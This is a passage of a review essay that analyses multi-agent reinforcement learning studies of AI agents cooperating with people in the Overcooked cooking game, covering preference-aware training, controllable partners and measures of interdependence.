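The third ingredient settles the matter, and the cook on the left can then make the same soup in another pot.

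A pair that has trained together could do this faster. If the cook on the right always adds the odd ingredient first, the first two ingredients are enough to identify the recipe, and two onions mean the recipe is three onions. But a new partner without this habit might add two onions and then broccoli. The cook on the left would have started on onion soup too early, and the team would lose 20 points for delivering it.

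Self-play agents learned to cook the right soups in this kitchen. Gessler and colleagues consider it fairly easy even for strangers, since waiting for a demonstration works with any partner who knows the recipe. They designed three harder types of kitchen:

- In *Grounded Coordination*, one cook sees the recipe and the other has to cook it. Pressing a button reveals the recipe for a while, but costs points.
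- In *Test-Time Protocol Formation*, there is no such button, but the game signals when a delivery was correct. Strangers can use this feedback to work out a code by trial and error, such as what it means to leave a dish on a certain counter.
- In *Demo Cook*, there is neither a button nor feedback. The ingredients that the informed cook puts in the pot are the main clue.

Ordinary self-play agents did badly with each other in all three. In the simpler Grounded Coordination kitchen, they averaged 154 points with themselves and −55 with others, because they had invented private signals to avoid losing points for pressing the button. Pool training raised the average with others only to −17. This supports the claim that encountering more states isn't enough when partners also have to communicate.

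State coverage still matters in the new game. In the simpler Demo Cook kitchen, pool training raised the agents' average score with other agents from 36 to 112, compared with the 170 they scored with themselves. In the larger Demo Cook kitchen, it raised the average only from 40 to 60. Fictitious co-play stayed above zero with other agents in all six kitchens but never averaged more than 46. Its pool contained only eight self-play agents at three stages of training.

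An agent that learns about its partner during play should have an advantage here. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, tested two methods for building such agents in OvercookedV2. Both use a neural network that chooses its next action based on a record of earlier play. One method trains the network on recordings of other agents improving from random to expert play, and the other trains it to predict what an expert would do. The partners' policies stayed fixed throughout.

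With unfamiliar partners or in unfamiliar kitchens, both methods often scored below random baselines, and they didn't clearly improve over long runs of games. The low scores may overstate the failure, because wrong soups are penalized and an agent that moves at random rarely delivers any soup. But the penalty doesn't easily explain the lack of improvement. CooT, the agent that Wang and colleagues tested with people in the original game, also works from a record of play, so its success there may not carry over to kitchens with hidden recipes.

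### Unfamiliar kitchens

*The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents can cope with a new partner and a new kitchen at the same time. The agents train in kitchens generated by a program, which places the walls, pots, ingredients and serving counters. Several of the training methods adjust the kitchens to the agent's current ability. The researchers then test the agents in the five original kitchens and 32 others, which the agents have never seen. In the original five, the agents also play with unfamiliar partners of low, medium and high skill.

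Only one combination of kitchen generator and neural network generalised even partially. Training in a huge range of kitchens worked well in the cross-environment study, but Ruhdorfer and colleagues object that the study generated its training kitchens by varying the test kitchens, which makes the task easier. They tested their own agents only with other agents, so their results don't show how people would do with a partner that is new to the kitchen.

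Unfamiliar kitchens could also help researchers study what people learn from an agent. If a player has learned from an agent to pass onions over a counter, a researcher could rotate the kitchen or move the pots and see whether the player still does it. A player who does has probably learned a general way of working with a partner, while one who doesn't may only have learned a route through one kitchen.

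### ChefBench

In the thesis *From Following to Leading*, Li (2026) built ChefBench on an extended version of Overcooked with richer coordination problems. People play in real time in a web browser. Li released 147 recordings of people playing with each other, nearly twice the 76 that Carroll's group kept for the original game.

The thesis also covers TALENTS, an agent that adapts to its partner's strategy. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), which introduced the agent, describes an extended kitchen that is probably similar to ChefBench. This kitchen has two recipes and three cooking stations. The cooks chop ingredients, boil rice, grill meat or mushrooms, fill plates, deliver the food and wash up. Orders have time limits, fast delivery earns a bonus, and a game lasts four minutes.

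The number of ways two cooks can divide the work grows quickly with the number of jobs. Onion soup involves roughly three jobs (filling the pot, fetching a dish and delivering the soup). If each job is assigned to one cook, there are 2³ = 8 possible divisions. The extended kitchen has six jobs, so there are 2⁶ = 64. These counts are only a rough guide, because many of the divisions would make little sense and the cooks can also swap jobs during the game.

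In human studies and tests of leading agents, Li found a far wider range of strategies in ChefBench than in earlier versions of the game. That is promising for a study of influence, but the strategies may not be equally good, because people who are new to a complicated game and under time pressure will also play badly in many different ways. Sorting the recordings by strategy and comparing the scores would help, although a strategy may look better than it is if good players favour it.

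Li also found a large and persistent performance gap between human and agent teams. If the agents are weaker, people may give up a good plan because the agent can't do its share. An experiment would then need a comparison partner that is equally weak but doesn't push people towards any particular plan.

Speed can have a similar effect in real-time play. The extended kitchen in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* runs at ten timesteps per second, but people typically manage only three or four actions per second, so the researchers slowed the agents down to match. At full speed, an agent could reach the nearest job first nearly every time and leave the person with whatever remained. If that was washing up, the person might appear to have chosen to specialise in it.

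The recordings of human pairs could provide a baseline for how often people change plans with a human partner. If people change plans at the same rate with an agent, the agent may not be doing anything unusual. A higher rate would be worth investigating, though it could also come from people testing what the agent can do.

### Leaving room for a change of plan

Suppose 95% of people pass onions over the counter when they play with a neutral partner. An agent that encourages this can raise the figure by at most five percentage points. An agent that discourages it has to persuade people to make fewer soups, so if they keep passing onions, that may only show that they want the points. If people are evenly split between two equally good plans, an agent can shift the split a long way in either direction without anyone losing points. Because the team score would stay the same, researchers would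 have to record which plan each person follows.

The pool-training results hint at which original kitchens are suitable. In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, separately trained agents worked together almost perfectly from the start, which Gessler and colleagues take as a sign that these kitchens have few high-scoring strategies. Coordination Ring looks more promising because it had the largest gap left after pool training, and they suspect it has two equally good strategies.

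However, a gap between agents appears only when their plans clash. If one cook prefers to fetch onions and the other tomatoes, and either soup earns the same, they may work together well and show no gap. An agent could still change which ingredient the person fetches. A better check would be to train agents to follow each plan, compare their scores, and then see which plan people choose with a neutral partner.

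Hidden recipes also make it harder to tell whether one cook has changed the other's strategy. When the informed cook in OvercookedV2 puts three onions in a pot and the other cook then makes onion soup, the first has changed what the second does, but only by revealing the current order. The second cook will make broccoli soup as soon as the order changes. To detect a change of strategy, researchers should look at choices that the recipe leaves open.

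The kitchens where strangers work out a code offer such a choice. One group of people could play with an agent that puts a dish on the left-hand counter for onion soup and on the right-hand counter for broccoli, and another group with an agent that does the opposite. Both codes work equally well, and most people would have no reason to favour either beforehand. Everyone would then play with the same new partner, and this time the person would be the one who sees the recipe. If each group starts by using its earlier agent's code, the agents have changed how people try to communicate, at least for the first few soups. This would not show that people prefer the code they learned, because they may just expect the new partner to know it.

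## Partners who prefer certain ingredients or a certain kind of teammate

Researchers who work with the cooking game use the word "preference" to mean either what a person likes to do in the kitchen, such as cooking with tomatoes, or which agent the person likes to cook with. Someone who loves cooking with tomatoes may still enjoy playing with an agent that only makes onion soup, because the agent is quick and stays out of the way. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) uses the word more loosely, applying it to the direction in which a partner walks around Coordination Ring, which could just as well be a habit.

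### How an onion ruins a tomato soup

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao et al., 2023) addresses a weakness of fictitious co-play (FCP). The partners in an FCP agent's pool all learned to play for the game's score, but a person may want something else.

Their example is a kitchen called Distant Tomato, with one order for three onions and another for three tomatoes. Both soups earn 20 points. Tomato soup cooks in 10 timesteps instead of 20, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is still the better choice. A soup that mixes the two earns nothing. When a cook who likes tomatoes plays here with an FCP agent, things can go wrong like this:

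1. In training, the agent's partners had all settled on onion soup, so a half-filled pot practically always needed another onion.
2. The cook makes two long trips and puts two tomatoes in the pot. One more tomato would make a soup worth 20 points.
3. The agent arrives with an onion and puts it in. The pot now holds three ingredients and starts cooking by itself.
4. The soup matches neither order. The cook's two trips have earned nothing, and the pot is out of use until someone takes the soup out.

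Yu and colleagues call step 3 a *catastrophic placement*, one that reduces the most the pot can still earn from a positive number to zero. After one or two of these, the cook has a good reason to fetch onions, whatever she prefers to cook with. If she does, the rest of the game goes well, and nobody would guess from the score that she wanted to make something else.

This is also a case of poor state coverage, since the agent has hardly ever encountered a pot with tomatoes in it. Starting its training games from situations other agents had reached, as Gessler and colleagues later did, probably wouldn't have helped, because those agents would have ignored the tomatoes too.

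### Training with hidden rewards

Yu and colleagues instead put partners with odd tastes into the pool. They call the method *hidden-utility self-play* (HSP), and it has two stages.

In the first stage, each training partner gets a reward of its own that its teammate can't see:

$$R_w(s,a^1,a^2)=\sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(s,a^1,a^2)$$

Each φ_k records whether a certain event happened in situation s when the two cooks took actions a¹ and a², and the weight w_k is how much the partner likes or dislikes that event. The program picks the weights at random from short lists. In Distant Tomato, picking up a tomato from the dispenser is worth 0, 10 or 20, and picking up an onion is worth −5, 0 or 5. Putting either one in a pot is worth −10, 0 or 10. A partner with the strongest preference for tomatoes gains 30 for each one it carries to a pot and loses 15 for each onion. The game's own points have a weight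 of 0 or 1, so some partners get no reward for delivering soup. The weight for a catastrophic placement is either 0 or 10, so about half of the partners are rewarded for spoiling a soup.

Each of these partners learns alongside a teammate that plays for the game's ordinary points. The researchers trained 36 of them and kept the 18 that differed most in how often they did things like picking up onions. They then added 18 ordinary partners (six agents, each at three stages of training).

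In the second stage, a new agent trains with partners drawn from this pool and tries to earn as many ordinary points as possible. It remembers the current game, so it can respond to what its partner has been doing.

A theorem in the paper says that hidden rewards can represent any partner that doesn't adapt. For every fixed policy, there is some hidden reward that makes it the partner's best way to play. The proof assumes players who also get a small bonus for varying their actions. If the game had just one decision, the reward would be

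$$R(a)=b+\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(a^*)}$$

where π(a) is how often the partner takes action a, a* is its most frequent action, α is the size of the bonus for variety and b is any number at all. For a cook who takes tomatoes 80% of the time and onions 20%, log(0.2/0.8) is about −1.39, so onions come out 1.39α below tomatoes.

The theorem is useful for building partners, but it also shows that a hidden reward fitted to a person's play is weak evidence of why they play that way. The formula gives the same answer whether the cook loves tomatoes, misread the recipe or walks that way out of habit. In longer games b can differ from one situation to the next, so many rewards fit the same play. A cook who enjoys picking up tomatoes and one who enjoys seeing a pot of tomato soup might be impossible to tell apart.

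It is also unclear how much the finished agent learns about its partner's taste. In the second stage of training in Distant Tomato, the agent earned bonuses for fetching a tomato when a pot contained only tomatoes and still had room, and for adding it. It lost 15 points for starting a tomato soup in an empty pot. The simplest policy that fits these bonuses is to finish whatever soup the partner has begun, which doesn't require knowing what she likes. A better test would be to empty all the pots after she has made three tomato soups and see which ingredient the agent fetches. It would probably fetch an onion, because it was penalized in training for starting tomato soups.

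### Scripted tomato lovers and real people

The team compared HSP with FCP and two other pool-based methods, *maximum entropy population-based training* (MEP) and *trajectory diversity* (TrajDiv), which reward the pool's members for differing from one another. Paired with the human clones that Carroll's group had made, HSP did slightly better than the rest in Asymmetric Advantages and about as well as the best of them in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The clones were trained only on games with onions, so they couldn't play in the tomato kitchens. They also covered a much narrower range of play than the people they imitated, judging by each player's share of the onions placed and the soups delivered.

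The team therefore wrote simple scripts with strong preferences. One only puts tomatoes in pots. With this partner in Distant Tomato, the FCP agent averaged less than one soup per game and the HSP agent almost fourteen. When the script also spent half its time delivering soup, the gap shrank, with the FCP agent scoring 178 points and the HSP agent 235.

For the human study, the team recruited 60 volunteers and assigned 12 to each of five kitchens. Over 90% had never played Overcooked. The volunteers first played freely with all four agents for as long as they liked, and ranked the agents by how much they helped. They then played 24 games, aiming for the highest score they could. The team slowed the agents down because people had disliked partners so fast that the human player could hardly contribute.

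In the free play, people clearly preferred HSP in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where they ranked MEP higher. In the scored games, HSP did best in Counter Circuit, by about one soup, and in Many Orders, a new kitchen that has three pots and also accepts a soup of one onion and two tomatoes. HSP averaged 383 points in Many Orders, compared with 317 to 324 for the other agents, mostly because they neglected the middle pot.

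The results from Distant Tomato are the most useful for judging an agent's effect on people. The third row of the table averages the scores from the two starting positions.

| Distant Tomato | FCP | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points with the tomato-only script | 16 | 20 | 23 | 278 |
| Points with people who favoured onions | 344 | 325 | 335 | 340 |
| Points with people, all games | 336 | 328 | 322 | 319 |
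| Wrong additions to a tomato pot, per game | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Correct additions to a tomato pot, per game | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

The agent whose score collapsed with the tomato script did at least as well with people as any other agent, and HSP had the lowest average of the four. These differences are small compared with the variation of 60 to 80 points between games. Yet participants generally agreed that HSP was the best partner in this kitchen.

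Unlike the scripted partner, people didn't have to use tomatoes. A score of 336 is about 17 soups, or 50 ingredients. The FCP agent made a wrong addition in roughly one game out of three and never made a correct one. If people had kept starting tomato soups, the agent would have spoiled far more of them, so most people must have been making onion soup with it.

The team reports that people had diverse biases for onions or tomatoes, but also warns that someone who wants a high score may adapt to the agent instead of making the soup they prefer. The average scores weakly suggest this. With HSP, the average across all games was 21 points lower than in games with people who favoured onions, while with FCP the difference was only 8. We would expect this if tomato lovers kept making their slower soup with HSP, which helped them, and gave it up with FCP, which didn't. With only 12 people in this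 kitchen, the pattern could easily be chance. Counting the first ingredient each person put into an empty pot with each agent would be a much better check.

### Preferences that change only when the partner does

Later work also uses partners with built-in preferences. *ZSC-Eval* (2023), a toolkit for testing agents with unfamiliar partners, generates its test partners by rewarding them for particular events. The paper acknowledges that these rewards take careful handcrafting and may not fully represent real partners.

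Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration*, made the partner's preferences hard to discover. Their kitchen has six ingredients and nine recipes. The agent prepares food on one side of a counter, and a rule-based partner on the other side serves it, but touches only the ingredients and dishes it prefers. A wall blocks the agent's view, so it has to walk round to see what the partner is doing. Walking round earns no immediate reward, and agents trained only for the game's reward soon stopped doing it.

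The team added a training bonus that rewards the agent for gathering information that identifies its partner. A second network sees the agent's record of play, and the bonus equals the probability this network assigns to the correct partner. With unfamiliar partners, the agent succeeded 55% of the time over five games, compared with 17% without the bonus and about 10% for the other methods.

Ma and colleagues also tested swapping the partner after five of the ten games without telling the agent. The agent monitored its rewards, and when it detected a change, it cleared its record and started exploring again. Its success rate was 44%.

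This works well if the partner really is someone new. But a person can also change her mind, possibly because of the agent. If she gives up on mushrooms because the agent never passes her any, and the agent then wipes its record, it loses the evidence of its effect on her. The experiments used no human partners, and each partner's preferences stayed fixed for as long as it played, so none could have changed in this way.

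### An agent with adjustable habits

McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, study what kind of partner people like, and in particular whether people like being able to control an AI teammate.

Their method, *Behavior Shaping*, gives tastes to the agent rather than to its partner. Both cooks earn 1 point for every soup that either of them delivers. On top of that, the agent gets a private reward for doing three jobs itself:

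$$r'=r+\omega_1 d+\omega_2 o+\omega_3 p$$

Here r is the shared reward, and d, o and p are 1 when the agent itself delivers a soup, puts an onion in a pot or puts a finished soup in a dish. At the start of each training game, the program draws the three weights ω at random from a bell curve around zero. The agent receives the weights as input and learns to play well under any combination. After training, anyone can change the agent's behaviour by setting each weight to −1 ("Discourage"), 0 ("Neutral") or 1 ("Encourage").

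The weights are large compared with the value of a soup. An agent with −1 for onions loses 3 points by filling a pot and gets only 1 point when the soup is delivered, so it is better off leaving the onions to its partner. With +1, it gains 3 points for filling the pot even if no one serves the soup.

In the first experiment, McDonald and Gonzalez set all the weights to zero and hid them. They wanted to see whether training with random weights, which had in effect given the agent practice with many kinds of cook, made it a better partner than ordinary self-play did. They recruited 59 people on Mechanical Turk, who each made ten comparisons, two in each of the five original kitchens. For each comparison, a person played one 45-second round with each agent, then chose the better partner.

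Pairs with the new agent delivered significantly more soups in four kitchens, and most people preferred it in the same four. The exception was Forced Coordination, where the cook on the right does all three adjustable jobs and the cook on the left only hands over onions and dishes. Changing the weights therefore doesn't produce different ways of sharing the work. It can also make training worse for the cook on the left, whose partner sometimes has a reason not to fill pots or deliver anything.

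The second half of that explanation can apply only indirectly. People always played on the left in this kitchen, so the agent was on the right, and a badly trained left-hand cook could have harmed it only by being a poor partner to practise with.

People liked the agent that helped them score more, so this experiment can't show whether they liked the agent itself or just the soup deliveries.

### Letting people set the controls

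The second experiment had 116 participants, who received a bonus for each soup. They played ten rounds in each of two of the five kitchens. In each kitchen, they played three rounds with a *controllable* partner, three with a *fixed* one and three with a *hidden* one, then chose which kind to play with in the tenth.

All three partners were the same trained agent. People adjusted two of the controllable partner's settings before each round, "Delivering Dishes" (which also covered putting soup in a dish) and "Onions in Pot". The fixed partner had random settings that people could see but not change. The hidden partner also had random settings, but people could not see them. The random settings never discouraged both behaviours at once, to avoid a useless partner.

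After each round, people rated on a 21-step scale how much they agreed that the partner was predictable, effective and enjoyable to work with. The table gives the differences in ratings, in steps, after adjusting for the kitchen, the settings and the score.

| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rather than hidden partner | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
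| Controllable rather than hidden partner | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| Each additional soup | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

Seeing the partner's settings made it more predictable but not noticeably more enjoyable, while being able to change them made it both. The effect of control on enjoyment was real but not enormous, about the same as that of one extra soup. People also gave higher ratings when they thought the partner had followed its settings, especially if they had chosen the settings themselves.

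In a statistical model that adjusted for each person's scores with each partner, most choices for the tenth round also went to the controllable partner in every kitchen.

It's less clear that people enjoyed control for its own sake. A person who hates carrying onions can make the controllable partner do it, while the fixed partner does it only by chance. The adjustment for settings doesn't remove this advantage, because people prefer different settings. To separate the effect of control from that of a good match, the researchers could ask everyone for their ideal settings, then give half of them a partner fixed at those settings.

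McDonald and Gonzalez also looked at which settings people chose for the last round. In Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, people tended to encourage one behaviour and discourage the other, although other settings scored as well or better on average. They suggest that people gave up some points for a more predictable partner. In Counter Circuit, people split between encouraging only onions and encouraging both behaviours, neither of which was the best choice. In Forced Coordination, where the agent has to do all these jobs, the vast majority encouraged both.

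People had tried at most three of the nine possible settings in that kitchen when they chose, so they may not have known that they were giving anything up. Some may also have wanted a clear division of labour, or a particular job for themselves, rather than predictability.

### Why the same rating can follow from opposite effects

Both lines of research take the person's preferences as given. In hidden-utility training, the program draws a partner's weights before the first game and never changes them. McDonald and Gonzalez let people show what they like through ratings and choices, but only after they have played. Measuring preferences after play is still the usual practice. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people played with three agents and ranked them once at the end, and 48 ranked the study's own agent first.

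A rating collected after play depends on what the agent did and on what the person likes by then:

$$\text{rating}=f(\text{agent's conduct},\ \text{preference after play})$$

The formula doesn't include the cook's preference before play. In an example with invented numbers, three cooks all start out preferring tomatoes, earn the same score, and rate only how well the agent helped them make the soup they like.

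| Agent | Cook prefers before | Agent helps to make | Cook prefers after | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tomato | Tomato | Tomato | 5 |
| B | Tomato | Onion | Onion | 5 |
| C | Tomato | Onion | Tomato | 2 |

Agent A satisfied its cook's preference and agent B changed its cook's preference, but both get the highest rating. Agent C behaved exactly like B but gets a low rating because its cook's preference didn't change. If the researchers trained new agents to earn high ratings, they would reward what A and B did equally.

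Counting mistakes doesn't distinguish A from B either. In Distant Tomato, a wrong addition counts only if the person has started a tomato soup. Agent A makes few wrong additions because it adds tomatoes, and B makes few because its human partner has stopped using tomatoes.

In practice it's worse, because people also rate agents higher for scoring well. A cook who still loves tomatoes but has switched to onions to score more might give agent C a 4, which is close to the other two cooks' ratings.

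In this example, we could tell A from B by asking each cook for her favourite soup before the first game, though real people would need to choose repeatedly.

An agent can also change what kind of teammate a person prefers. Someone who has never thought about controlling a teammate may come to expect it after three rounds with access to its settings. McDonald and Gonzalez's data could hint at this, because every participant chose a partner twice, once in each kitchen. If more people chose the controllable partner the second time, with the order of the kitchens balanced, their preference for control may have grown with use, or they may just have become better at using the settings.

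## Counting who depends on whom in a team

A recording of a cooking game shows each time one player left an onion on a counter and whether the other player picked it up. Researchers can use it to check how much the two players relied on each other without asking them. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure that counts cases of *constructive interdependence*, where one player's action enables an action by the other that contributes to the finished dish. Biswas and colleagues wanted to know whether agents that score well with people also cooperate with them.

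### From a recording to a list of facts

The game stores each moment as a long row of numbers. Biswas and colleagues translate this into a list of facts that are true at that moment, such as *counter-empty*, *pot-ready* or *soup-served*. The format comes from STRIPS, a planning system from 1971. It describes each action a by three sets of facts:

- pre(a), the *preconditions*, which must be true before the player can take the action
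- add(a), the facts that the action makes true
- del(a), the facts that it makes false

An *interdependence* is a pair of actions by two different players, where the effect of the earlier action supplies a precondition of the later one:

$$\text{add}(a_j^{t_0})\subseteq\text{pre}(a_i^{t_0+k}),\qquad i\neq j$$

Player j, the *giver*, acts at timestep t₀, and player i, the *receiver*, acts k timesteps later. Read literally, the formula requires every effect of the giver's action to be a precondition of the receiver's action. That is too strict, because putting down an onion also empties the giver's hands, which doesn't affect the receiver. The software described in the paper's extended version, *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025), requires only that a precondition match any one effect of the other player's earlier actions.

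An interdependence counts as constructive if it is both *goal-reaching* and *non-looping*. It is goal-reaching if the object's final state is part of the team's goal, as when an onion ends up in a soup rather than still on the counter when the game ends. It is non-looping if the giver never gets the object back in the same state and the receiver never had it in that state before.

### One onion, passed and passed back

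Suppose cook A is near the onions in Counter Circuit and cook B is near the pot.

| Timestep | Action | Preconditions | What becomes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A takes an onion from the dispenser | A's hands are empty | A holds the onion |
| 14 | A puts it on the counter | A holds the onion, the counter is empty | The onion is on the counter |
| 19 | B picks it up | The onion is on the counter, B's hands are empty | B holds the onion |
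| 21 | B puts it in the pot | B holds the onion, the pot has room | The onion is in the soup |

The actions at timesteps 14 and 19 form an interdependence, because B could not have picked up the onion from the counter if A hadn't put it there. The onion ends up in a soup, A never gets it back, and B had never held it before, so this counts as one constructive interdependence.

Now suppose that at timestep 21 B puts the onion back on the counter, and A picks it up and carries it to the pot herself. This makes two handovers, one in each direction, and both are goal-reaching because the onion still ends up in a soup. But both count as *non-constructive* interdependencies, the first because A later gets back the onion she gave away, and the second because she had already held it.

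If B instead cooks A's onion and puts the finished soup on the counter for A to serve, both handovers count, because A gets her onion back in a different state.

The result depends on which facts and actions the researcher writes down. The extended version gives the example of a simulated rescue where a firefighter puts out a fire and a nurse then treats a victim in the same room. The nurse could have treated the victim while the fire was burning, but it would have taken 100 timesteps instead of 20. Putting out the fire therefore supplies a precondition only if quick treatment is listed as a separate action. Keeping out of someone's way in a narrow kitchen is a similar kind of help, but it isn't counted because the listed kitchen actions are all things like picking up an onion or filling a pot.

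Intentions don't affect the count either. A cook who puts down an onion just to free her hands counts as a giver if the other cook uses it.

### Four kinds of agent in two kitchens

The experiments tested FCP, MEP, HSP and a newer method, COLE. All four train an agent with a pool of self-play partners and reward it mainly for the team score. The agents played in two layouts, Forced Coordination, where neither cook can deliver a soup alone, and Counter Circuit, where either can.

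In Counter Circuit, each agent first played 50 games with a scripted cook that kept putting onions on the counter for the agent to cook and serve. HSP and FCP never used these onions and scored zero, although HSP had done well with the scripted tomato lover. MEP left 76% of the offered onions unused and averaged 43 points, while COLE left 89% unused and averaged 36. COLE's games contained 0.6 constructive interdependencies on average, compared with 4.4 if both cooks had followed the passing plan. MEP's average is 0.83 in the results table but 1.83 in the text, compared with 6.6 under the plan. This upper limit differs between agents and is zero for HSP and FCP, so it probably depends on how many soups each pair delivered.

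The agents also played with copies of themselves, with a human model and with people. The researchers recruited 36 university students aged 18 to 31, nearly two thirds of whom didn't know the game. Five took part in a pilot and the other 31 in the final study. The table shows the averages for play with people.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: points | Constructive inter-dependencies | Offers not taken up | Forced Coordination: points | Constructive inter-dependencies | Offers not taken up |
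|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.37 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.69 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.05 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 0.97 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.06 | 37% |

An "offer" here is any action by the person that could have started a handover, such as putting an onion on a counter. In Counter Circuit, the agents left 70% to 98% of these offers unused. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the agents often reject people's attempts to cooperate.

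That may well be true, but the percentages probably overstate it. In Forced Coordination, a cook at the dispensers has little reason to put an onion on the counter except to pass it on, and the agent cannot get one any other way. Even there, nearly two in five offers went unused, perhaps because the pots were full or time ran out. In Counter Circuit, people also have their own reasons to put things down. A better measure of rejection would be how often an empty-handed agent walked past an onion on the counter and fetched another from the dispenser.

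The totals also combine handovers in both directions. FCP took up fewer than 2% of people's offers in Counter Circuit, yet its games had about one constructive interdependence each. The person probably often picked up something the agent had left lying around. Since the software identifies the giver and receiver in each handover, the researchers could report the two directions separately and answer the question in the paper's title more directly.

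### Do score and cooperation come apart?

Biswas and colleagues found that the number of constructive interdependencies correlated strongly with the score in Forced Coordination (r = 0.81) but weakly in Counter Circuit (r = 0.19). They conclude that the score is a reasonable proxy for cooperation in kitchens where players must cooperate, but a poor one elsewhere.

The correlation is strong mostly because each soup requires a fixed number of handovers. In Forced Coordination, three onions and a dish have to cross the counter for every soup, so each 20 points require four handovers. With human partners, the averages work out to between 3.9 and 4.0 constructive interdependencies per soup for all four agents. This is good evidence that the software counts correctly, but it also means the count adds very little information to the score.

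The simulation results are less consistent. When COLE played with itself in Forced Coordination, it scored 200 points, which should take 40 handovers, but the count is only 30.4. MEP's constructive counts are identical with itself and with the human model (1.05 in one kitchen and 29.5 in the other), although its scores differ. The identical counts could be a copying error.

The most convincing evidence for Counter Circuit comes from self-play, where COLE and HSP both scored 120 points with copies of themselves, but COLE averaged 10.2 constructive interdependencies and HSP 1.8. If these counts are roughly right, two pairs can deliver the same number of soups while relying on each other to very different degrees.

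The weak correlation in Counter Circuit is harder to interpret. Teams with a human partner averaged only about one or two constructive interdependencies per game, so a single chance handover makes a big difference to the count, and a weak correlation is not very surprising. COLE had both the highest average score with people and the highest average count.

In Counter Circuit self-play, COLE had more constructive interdependencies (10.2) than non-constructive ones (6.6), although the paper reports that non-constructive ones consistently outnumbered constructive ones. In the best-scoring human-agent pairs, constructive interdependencies were the majority for three of the four agents.

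A pair can also cooperate without handing anything over. Two cooks who each make their own soups and stay out of each other's way may do very well in Counter Circuit. Team researchers call this *pooled interdependence*, where members work separately and their results add up. Biswas and colleagues deliberately left it out and named other kinds of cooperation as future work. They found that a team can score well with few useful handovers. Such a team may still be cooperative, depending on what else the players did for each other.

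### Rewarding an agent for handovers

The researchers attribute the low counts to agents rarely discovering handovers in training. Putting an onion on the counter helps only if the partner has learned to pick it up, and early in training the partner hasn't. Carrying the onion to the pot works with any partner, so both players settle on that, even where passing would be faster. Game theorists call this a *shadowed equilibrium*, where players miss a good joint plan because each gets bad results from trying its half alone.

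As a remedy, Biswas and colleagues added the count to the reward:

$$r_{\text{modified}}=r_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,r_{\text{teaming}}$$

Here r_task is the ordinary reward, r_teaming measures constructive interdependencies, and the weight α was 0.3. The researchers trained FCP, MEP and HSP agents for 5 million timesteps with each version of the reward. The number of constructive interdependencies hardly changed during training with the ordinary reward, but rose steadily for all three methods with the modified reward, while the score stayed about the same.

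The researchers call these experiments preliminary, and the results are learning curves from training, not tests with people. Unsurprisingly, agents do more of what they are rewarded for. More interestingly, the extra handovers didn't lower the team's score, although they apparently didn't raise it either. If passing onions is the better plan in Counter Circuit, agents that had properly learned it should have scored higher.

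The non-looping condition stops an agent from collecting the bonus by passing the same onion back and forth. But the agent can still earn the bonus by handing over an onion it could have carried to the pot just as quickly. An agent trained this way also benefits when its partner takes the matching role. If a person would rather make her own soups, the agent has an incentive to get her to rely on it instead, even when the team gains nothing.

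### When people take over the deliveries

McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, used a simpler measure, the number of soups each player delivered. It shows each player's share of one job rather than whether one player's actions made the other's possible, but the study followed people through 20 games with the same partner. CoGrid is a software library for building grid-based games, and the Multi-User Gymnasium turns such games into online experiments. The researchers demonstrated both with a copy of Cramped Room, the small kitchen where either cook can do everything.

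The researchers recruited 29 people on Mechanical Turk to play with an agent trained in self-play, and another 40 to play in pairs. After exclusions for inactivity or leaving the page, 23 people remained in the first group and 18 pairs in the second. People who played with the agent saw a simulated waiting room for 5 to 25 seconds, as if the system were finding them a human partner.

The human pairs improved steadily over the 20 games. The human-agent pairs' scores didn't change significantly, but the person delivered a growing share of the soups. People seemed more inclined to serve than to put onions in the pot, although this made no observable difference to the team's performance. McDonald and Gonzalez think people probably did keep learning, but that this didn't show because the agent could do most of the work alone.

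The agent's policy was fixed, so a steady trend over 20 games must have started with a change in how the people played. The score stayed flat, so it would not have shown this change.

People may have changed for reasons other than the agent. They may have become quicker at the controls and started reaching the finished soup before the agent did. They may also have found serving more satisfying than fetching onions, because the points arrive when a dish is served. The bonus of three cents per dish delivered may have played a part too, since anyone who thought that only their own deliveries counted had a good reason to serve as many as possible. McDonald and Gonzalez present the study as a demonstration of their software, not as a definitive experiment, and they show the division of deliveries only for people who played with the agent.

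### What the agent is compared with

Average delivery share is useless for comparison with human pairs. When one player's share goes up, the other's goes down, so the average over both players is always 50%. A better measure is how often each player goes to serve in particular moments, such as when a soup is ready and both players have empty hands and are equally close to the dishes. If people become just as eager to serve with a human partner, the trend doesn't need an explanation specific to the agent. Participants would also have to be assigned to the groups at random. McDonald and Gonzalez recruited their groups separately, so the groups may have differed from the start.

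A group that played 20 games alone and then one with the agent would show how much of the change is due to practice. If these players deliver as large a share in the shared game as other people do after 20 games with the agent, practice with the controls is probably enough to explain the change. If they deliver much less, experience with a partner matters. A third group that practised with a human partner would show whether the partner has to be this agent.

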